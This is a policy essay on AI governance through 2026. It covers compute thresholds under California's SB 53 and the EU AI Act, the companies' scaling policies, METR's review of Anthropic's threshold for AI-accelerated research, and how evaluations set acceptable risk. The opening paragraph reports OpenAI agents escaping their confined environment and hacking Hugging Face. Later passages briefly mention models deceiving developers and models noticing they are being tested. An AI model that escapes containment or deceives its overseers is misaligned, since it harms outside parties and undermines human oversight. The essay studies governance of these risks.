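In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their confined environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a compute threshold. However, the law also has a harm test. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the remaining one concerns a model that deceives its own developer. An attack that hurt nobody and did limited damage might have escaped the law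 even if the compute threshold had been 10²⁵.

The changes that narrowed SB 53 before it passed probably matter here too. According to the September 2025 analysis, one concession to opponents was to count some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm. That change drew less attention than a compute threshold does, but it may have kept the hack out of the state's reporting system. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

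California has since reopened the question of coverage. In November a state report recommended that the government set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the Legislature on the recommendations in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also treats the question of which companies the law should cover as unsettled in California.

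The same disclosure matters less in Europe, because a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵, and the Commission could designate a model that fell below it. The European rule instead risks covering too many models, since the number above the threshold may grow fivefold or more between 2025 and 2028. If many of them turn out to be unremarkable, the Commission will have to consider many rebuttals or raise the threshold.

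### Drift, and the comparison with monetary targets

Compute thresholds share a weakness with Britain's money-supply targets, which failed when money growth turned out to be a poor guide to inflation. Legislators want to control dangerous abilities but have set thresholds for compute, which is easier to count, and the relationship between compute and ability is now changing.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law, in its strict form, doesn't quite fit compute thresholds, because a threshold can go out of date without anybody gaming it. Compute is expensive, so developers have good reason to economise on it whether or not a law counts it. There is no good evidence that Anthropic kept its models below 10²⁶ operations to escape regulation, and the company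 has asked for a threshold that would cover more of them.

The comparison also fails because the money-supply targets were meant to bind ministers, who visibly missed them, while a compute threshold restrains companies. A government can't miss a compute threshold, so no embarrassing statistic appears when it stops working. The only sign is that the law covers fewer of the dangerous models, and the public couldn't see this until a company chose to publish its figures.

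The Treasury could also switch to another definition of money when it missed a target. California's threshold has the opposite problem. Changing it takes a new statute, so it can stay wrong for longer, but a governor can't redefine it to avoid bad publicity. The European threshold falls between the two. The Commission can change it without a new Act, but has to do so publicly and give the Parliament and member governments a chance to object.

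Ministers used the money-supply targets partly to deflect blame for high interest rates. Officials might use a compute threshold the same way, by saying after a disaster that the model responsible was below it. California's response to the Hugging Face hack came fairly close to this, since the state could say that the incident fell outside its reporting rules. That didn't protect Governor Newsom for long. Wiener blamed him by name for the narrower law, and within about ten weeks Newsom was proposing a stronger one.

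### The case for a crude number

A defender of thresholds can reply that critics expect too much of them. On this view, compute is meant to pick out, from thousands of models, the few that deserve a closer look, much as doctors use age to decide whom to screen for a disease. Tests and expert judgment can then assess how dangerous those models are.

Compute suits a law meant to make developers prepare for danger in advance, when a test of the finished model would come too late. A developer can calculate compute before training begins from the number of parameters and the amount of text it plans to use. SB 53 takes advantage of this early calculation by covering companies that have started to train a frontier model, as well as those that have finished.

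An inspector can also check the figure in a second way, from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of capacity. They would need about 104 days to reach the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the 400-billion-parameter model. If the developer's records showed 300 days, the inspector would have reason to ask what the chips had been doing. This comparison doesn't require agreement on what counts as dangerous.

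An inspector needs a developer's records to check its training compute, and the public doesn't have them. SB 53 requires release reports to state the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but the committee's list of required contents doesn't include training compute. A developer can also meet the requirement with the document it normally publishes with a new model, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the developer published it because the law applies or because it always publishes one. California could easily fix this by requiring developers to publish the training compute, perhaps rounded to protect trade secrets.

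A law could define the models it covers by what they can do instead of by a crude compute number. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the American institute develop such a definition, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. This would deal with efficient models directly. It would also replace the rule with an appointed body's judgment, and companies would have reason to dispute each test that brought them under the law. The institute would need more money and more access to models than it has now. A compute threshold avoids most of those disputes, but only by ignoring evidence of what models can do.

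The European arrangement seems the better of the existing ones because it uses compute to decide which developers must come forward, then lets officials correct the result in either direction. Its success depends on whether the Commission uses that power. If nobody ever rebuts the presumption and the Commission never designates a model below the threshold, the arrangement would work just like California's fixed definition.

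### Verdicts on the six choices

The baseline for comparison is the period before October 2023, when neither American nor European law singled out AI models by training compute and developers decided for themselves which models needed special care. The verdicts are current as of early December 2026.

| Choice | Position under the threshold laws | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | California's statute lists causes and sets minimum losses. The EU's code of practice names four kinds of risk. | Newly opened |
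| Who has to comply | Legislators chose the lines in public, but American developers needn't say which models cross them. | Newly opened for the line; hidden for individual models in the American states |
| How to measure danger | Compute settles coverage only. California leaves developers to choose their own tests and describe them. | Not moved in California |
| How much risk to accept | The thresholds set no limit on it. | Not moved |
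| What happens at the line | Developers owe reports and other precautions, and opponents can argue for stronger duties. | Newly opened |
| Who may change the rule | The Commission can amend the EU line. State legislatures can amend theirs, unless Congress overrides them. | Newly opened |

The last conclusion could change quickly. If Congress passed a bill like Anthropic's October draft, the federal government would take over the power to set some of these rules from the states. The revised FRONTIER Act would instead make federal law a minimum, so California could presumably set stricter rules.

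This table overstates what someone in California can do about a particular model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. They can ask the Legislature to lower the threshold for all models, but SB 53 gives no official the power to bring that one model under the law, however alarming its test results. In Europe, they could press the Commission to designate it.

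## Companies' own scaling policies

The compute laws mostly leave developers to decide what to do when a model turns out to be dangerous. The most detailed rules on this are the developers' own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Under all three policies, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company should have certain safeguards in place, and managers decide whether it does. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For models above this threshold, Anthropic promises filters against dangerous requests, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and protection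 against theft of the model. The chief executive and Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the company's assessment of the risk is adequate and what to do about it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and has internal councils approve the response when a model gets near one.

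### Who can change the rules

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Who may change it | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google |
| Notice to the public | Publication by the day the change takes effect | No fixed period | No fixed period |
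| If rivals are less careful | Most promises to delay no longer apply | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Google treats some safeguards as advice to the whole industry |

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, before it changes the scaling policy, but the trust can't veto the change. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's prospectus for investors, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

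The clauses about competitors matter most in a close race. Suppose Anthropic has a model that can do most of its research, and a careless rival is two months behind. Anthropic has promised to delay if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It has also promised that, if there is strong evidence that every frontier competitor can show it has the danger under control, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither condition holds here, so Anthropic would be free to go ahead. In cases the promises don't cover, it says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause. If its argument for going ahead rested largely on what rivals were doing, the board and the trust would have to approve the risk report, and the company would have to publish an analysis of the competition.

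OpenAI's clause applies when a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more cautious than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause does state its trigger explicitly and require a public admission, but OpenAI's managers decide whether the conditions are met.

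### What has changed since 2023

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tightened |
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full assessments instead of three | Relaxed |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind recommends security levels for each threshold | Tightened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Relaxed |
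| April 2025 | OpenAI adds the clause on competitors | Relaxed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from the thieves its main security standard must stop | Relaxed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its promise to hold back whatever its rivals do | Relaxed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months | Tightened |
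| April 2026 | Anthropic lets the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the AI research threshold | Relaxed |

The February 2026 change was the largest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. GovAI credits the new version with more transparency, though most of the information still comes from the company, and worries that other developers will cite it to justify weakening their own commitments.

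Several of Anthropic's changes follow this pattern, in which the company replaces a limit on its conduct with a duty to explain itself. This has some value for outsiders, but a risk report doesn't restore the 2023 promise to pause for anyone who relied on it.

Some relaxations came after the rule had become inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the deadline to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The company's explanation, that a short deadline produced rushed tests, is plausible. But as with Gordon Brown's Golden Rule, those bound by the rule could also adjust it.

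OpenAI's first framework allowed a model's release only if it scored "medium" or lower on every tracked risk with its safeguards in place. OpenAI (2023) called that framework a living document. Under the 2025 version, the test is instead whether the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, calls the new structure more sensible but says the document is not "much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

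### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's most contested threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The danger is that each model helps build a better one so quickly that nobody has time to check the new models. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

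For the second test to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend would lead to even faster progress if it continued.

"Double" here means two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and also make their methods 3 times as efficient, so that

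effective growth = 3 × 3 = 9.

Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company going at double speed would achieve 81-fold growth in one year. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, better methods have to provide the remaining 27-fold growth. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years' worth of improved methods in one year.

Researchers have to work faster still. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit in California that tests advanced AI models, but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

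rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stayed the same, researchers would need 3² = 9 times as much effective labour to triple the rate. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, rising to about 10 now because researchers have already found many of the easier improvements.

Much therefore depends on which quantity has to double. The February 2026 wording could have meant either researchers' productivity or the models' overall progress, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. If it had chosen productivity, it would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier. In July it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This is a defensible definition of a runaway process, but it means that AI could do most of the research at Anthropic without the company having crossed the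 threshold.

Anthropic had already found the threshold hard to apply. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report from that month and found its conclusion on automated research inadequately supported. The report cited a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the risk.

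The public version of the next report, released in August, stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

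METR published its criticism on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate but left out the company's own doubt, which readers needed to know how close the decision was.

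On the same day, METR released a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, it had examined scores for unreleased models, training data and forecasts, and had interviewed staff. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. An index combining many benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmarks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

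Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger the threshold addresses. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much of the redaction served each purpose.

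METR could at least disclose that it had encountered redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It had earlier reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The terms of that review were stricter and allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing.

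### How much discretion the rule left

In early November, before METR published, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

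The policy's wording allowed that answer and others. The phrase "observe or expect" let Anthropic wait for measurements or act on a forecast. Anthropic could also choose how to measure progress and which earlier period to compare it with. METR noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 might have exaggerated the later increase. The same rule probably supported a "yes" in July and a "not yet" in early November.

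It is unclear why Anthropic changed its statement when it did. METR's study or new forecasts may have prompted the change. It may also have mattered that the statement appeared in a prospectus, because American law makes a company liable for misleading investors there. If so, prospective investors had more influence over Anthropic than any other outsiders did.

The rule left Anthropic more freedom over what to do next. Crossing the threshold brings in plans for closer monitoring of internal research and much stronger security, but it doesn't trigger an automatic pause. It also means that an outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and has had important material removed. Anthropic based its statement on future models, so whether any current model counts as highly capable is open to argument. Amodei's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, went beyond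 what the threshold automatically required.

Still, specifying a number had some effect. If the policy had only promised to watch for "rapid" progress, METR's estimate of two would not have contradicted anything. The July revision didn't help Anthropic avoid the threshold either, because it excluded only cases where overall progress had not accelerated, and METR found that it had.

OpenAI set a different threshold for the same danger. Its framework treats self-improvement as Critical if AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company that doubled its earlier pace would be over Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's. Neither company has shown that danger begins at its threshold, and readers can't use the companies' labels to compare their progress.

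### The dispute over perplexity

One solution would be for all developers to accept the same limit. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when developers have shown that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. As a measure, they suggested perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

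Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its model could go below that limit.

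Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A model could then stay within a perplexity limit while its dangerous abilities grew.

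Perplexity has one clear advantage over Anthropic's own threshold. If two laboratories test their models on the same text, divided into the same units, anyone can compare their figures. But a doubling of progress depends on each company's past and on evidence it may keep secret. Perplexity may work best as one of several figures that companies must disclose. As the only binding limit, it would probably fail in the same way compute thresholds are failing.

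Neither side in this dispute sees much value in a purely voluntary promise by one company. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A limit agreed among the companies would solve that problem, but the companies would then decide how far AI may exceed human ability, unless governments took over the agreement.

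### What California's law adds

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers that exceed its compute threshold to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and handles risks from models it uses only internally. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

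California enforces the promises in developers' frameworks but, for the most part, does not decide how demanding they must be. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For example, if a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and then skips the test, the attorney general could take it to court. If the developer had first changed the framework to drop the test, the attorney general could insist only on a published justification.

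The attorney general can also act against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general would have a weak case against Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", because the company's central estimate was below two. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list accelerated AI research by itself either.

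The best-known policies may not be the ones that the law enforces. Anthropic states in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to describe how its practices fit the laws of California and Europe (OpenAI 2026). It said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and went beyond what the law required. The attorney general probably cannot act on a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, unless a false statement about it would mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

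Companies have an obvious reason to make their legal promises less ambitious than their voluntary ones. This isn't necessarily bad, since developers might stop publishing goals if they feared a lawsuit over each one. But anyone who wants to know what a company must do has to read its compliance document.

The law can also make a company address a harm it had dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of risk, the same four as in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI can still leave manipulation out of the Preparedness Framework, but it must now cover it elsewhere.

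### Whether the typology fits a company

Anthropic's scaling policy resembles the rule-based tactic of depoliticization and, like an inflation target, is meant to solve the time-inconsistency problem. But it does not depoliticize anything in the narrow sense of politics, because no minister delegated anything to Anthropic.

Anthropic's scaling policy is less binding than an inflation target because the company's own executives propose changes and its board approves them. In that respect the policy is closer to Gordon Brown's Golden Rule, although Anthropic has let an outside evaluator see evidence that could embarrass the company.

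Whether scaling policies count as depoliticization also depends on the baseline. Managers used to make the decisions these policies cover in private. Publishing the policies opened the criteria to public debate, and SB 53 then brought some of those criteria under a legislature's authority. In Hay's terms, both changes are politicization, even though a company first chose to publish for its own reasons.

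Critics can answer that companies publish rules to keep governments from writing stricter ones. The laws offer some support for this. GovAI says that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California's legislators kept the practice of letting each developer write its own framework and choose its own thresholds. Without company frameworks to build on, they might have set a common limit, as legislators do for pollutants in drinking water.

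Without the companies' policies, legislators might have passed no law at all rather than a stricter one, given Newsom's veto in 2024 and the concessions that SB 53 needed a year later. Unless there is evidence that legislators dropped a stricter proposal because of the policies, it is easier to defend the smaller claim that the policies gave legislators a template that left the hardest decisions with the companies.

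The events of November strengthen the case that published rules give outsiders a standard to hold companies to. METR could compare Anthropic's progress with a number the company had chosen, and Cotra could quote the definition and say that Anthropic had met it. After METR disclosed how much it couldn't publish, Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Four days after Cotra's article, Anthropic said that the threshold had been met. Critics were thus fairly successful in disputing whether the company had crossed its threshold, but they had much less basis for arguing about what it should do afterwards, because by then the policy no longer promised a pause.

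### Verdicts on the six choices

The baseline is the period before September 2023, when developers had no published scaling policies. The verdicts are as of early December 2026.

| Choice | Position under the companies' policies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Companies publish their lists, and critics noticed when OpenAI dropped persuasion. | Newly opened |
| Who has to comply | Companies once volunteered. California now requires a framework from large developers. | Relocated to the legislature |
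| How to measure danger | Companies publish definitions, but Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence on its research threshold. | Newly opened for definitions; hidden for that evidence |
| How much risk to accept | Executives decide, though Anthropic promises to publish its reasons. | Not moved |
| What happens at the line | Outsiders can read the planned safeguards and dispute them, but Anthropic has dropped its firmest promise to pause. | Newly opened |
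| Who may change the rule | Company leaders or boards decide. California can demand reasons for changes to the legal framework. | Not moved |

The verdict on evidence is the most likely to change. If Congress obtained the redacted material, elected politicians could question Anthropic about it even if the public never saw it. The verdict on what happens at the threshold could become less favourable, because a company can remove a promise from a voluntary policy on the same day it announces the change.

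## Evaluations and the level of risk accepted

The companies' policies require managers to act once a model reaches a stated level of ability, so the method of measuring that ability matters a lot. The people who run a test make several choices before there is a score, and somebody has to make another afterwards, even though the score can look like the least political part of the arrangement.

### The judgements inside an evaluation

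A developer that wants to know whether its new model would help people break into hospital computer networks first has to decide which attackers to test for. A teenager and a foreign intelligence service would use the model differently, so a test designed around the teenager may reveal little about what the intelligence service could do with it. Someone also has to decide which dangers to test for. The benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 measures hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology might never reach its threshold.

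The testers can't attack a real hospital, so they need tasks to stand in for the threat. They might build practice networks and count a success whenever the model retrieves a hidden file, which a computer can check. If nobody watches these networks for intruders, the model will look more dangerous than it is. Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's abilities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it.

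Then there is the question of how hard to try. Developers train models to refuse some requests for help with hacking, so unless the testers switch the refusals off, they may learn little about the underlying ability. They can also give the model better tools or more attempts. If it breaks into a given network 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

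The 5% and 64% figures are both correct. Which one matters depends on whether a real attacker could fail many times without anybody noticing, which the testers have to guess.

A score also needs to be compared with human performance. Suppose 4 of 40 beginners succeed at the tasks with only a search engine, and 8 of another 40 succeed with the model's help. Of 40 professionals working without the model, 24 succeed. The model has doubled the beginners' success rate, but it looks harmless if their results are compared with the professionals'.

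Which of these facts matters depends on the pass mark. If the developer had promised to delay any model with which more than a quarter of beginners succeed, it could release this one, because only 20% did. If it had promised to delay any model that doubles beginners' success rate, it would have to delay the release.

With so few people, chance could also explain the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25. This proves neither danger nor safety, so the release decision depends on whether managers require proof of danger to delay a model or proof of safety to release it. Statisticians can calculate the interval, but they have no special authority on who should bear the risk of a mistake.

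Even with a perfect measurement, the developer would still have to estimate how many people would attack hospitals, how well the hospitals would defend themselves, and how much the same model would help the defenders. Models' reasoning often includes the possibility that they are being tested, so evaluators also have to judge whether a model would behave the same way in ordinary use.

### METR's time horizon

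METR's best-known measure shows how much can depend on one technical setting. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR timed people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

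where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and the horizon is shorter.

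For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures give a β of about 0.58, and the formula then gives the horizon at any other success rate. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

| Success rate required | Horizon for the same model | Basis |
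|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 200 hours | Extrapolated from the curve |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Extrapolated from the curve |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolated from the curve |

The top and bottom rows are not reliable measurements. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so a figure of 200 hours lies far outside the data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

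Opus 4.5's measured time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates differ by a factor of more than ten. If a law required special precautions for any model with a horizon above one hour, it would have applied to Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's work should care about the 80% figure, or a stricter one, while a hacker who can keep trying may be satisfied with a 10% success rate. When the worry is misuse, a stricter success rate is therefore less cautious, contrary to the usual instinct, because it makes the model look less capable.

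The choice matters less for measuring progress. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, although a participant in the forum discussion *METR time horizons now 10x/year* thought the two had begun to diverge.

The choice of tasks also matters. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, pointed out that leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. METR publishes enough for others to find the measure's weak points, so it would be unfair to call the measure arbitrary. But a legislator who wrote "time horizon" into a law would have to specify the success rate, the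 tasks and the version, and each of these could determine whether a particular model was covered.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are dangers large enough to affect the whole European market. Since July 2025, they have been able to show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

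A developer that signs the chapter has to define measurable levels for each risk, say which levels it would accept, and justify that choice. It also has to leave a margin for error, and it can't go ahead with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code requires a company to decide how much risk is acceptable but does not set the level itself. The Commission can demand information, test the model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers let officials reject a developer's decision, which no American agency can openly do. But the public would find it hard to take part, because companies need to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

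Nobody in the US government has formally said what level of risk from AI is acceptable. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary of the June order, states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The classified benchmark determines which models are powerful enough for officials to review, but it doesn't set how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to hold it back.

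Officials did make such a judgement that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control power against Anthropic, and the company suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit that is suing the government over its AI testing rules, notes that officials had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. Officials evidently judged the risk too high on 12 June and low enough on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened its security, but the government hasn't published the standard it applied. This may be why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system.

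A company's own report tends to answer in words. Both Anthropic and METR used the word "low" for the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in the summer of 2026. Readers can't tell whether that means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Suppose it meant one in a thousand for each model, and ten developers released four such models a year each. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be

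1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

Each company would have accepted a risk of 0.1%, but nobody would have accepted the total risk of 3.9%. Managers can't really decide on the total because they control only their own releases, so that decision would fall to a public body, if to anyone.

### A public limit in aviation

Aviation regulators do set a numerical limit on risk. Under European and American guidance for certifying large aircraft, any system failure that could destroy the plane should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The manufacturer does the engineering analysis, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

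The European guidance explains where the number came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, so they divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

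The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Regulators made a value judgement when they decided that safety should be no worse than in the past, and they could have demanded that it be ten times better. An engineer, a pilots' union or a member of parliament can read the reasoning and object to any step.

An AI regulator couldn't simply copy this method, because it has no long record of accidents to start from. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a gradual approach. Companies would set limits on risk, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. They would use those limits to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and would base most decisions on these thresholds. But the three think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits, and that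 these limits should play a larger part in decisions as risk estimates improve.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and 16 companies promised to define their own. Most of the companies have since done so, but the governments do not seem to have produced shared thresholds.

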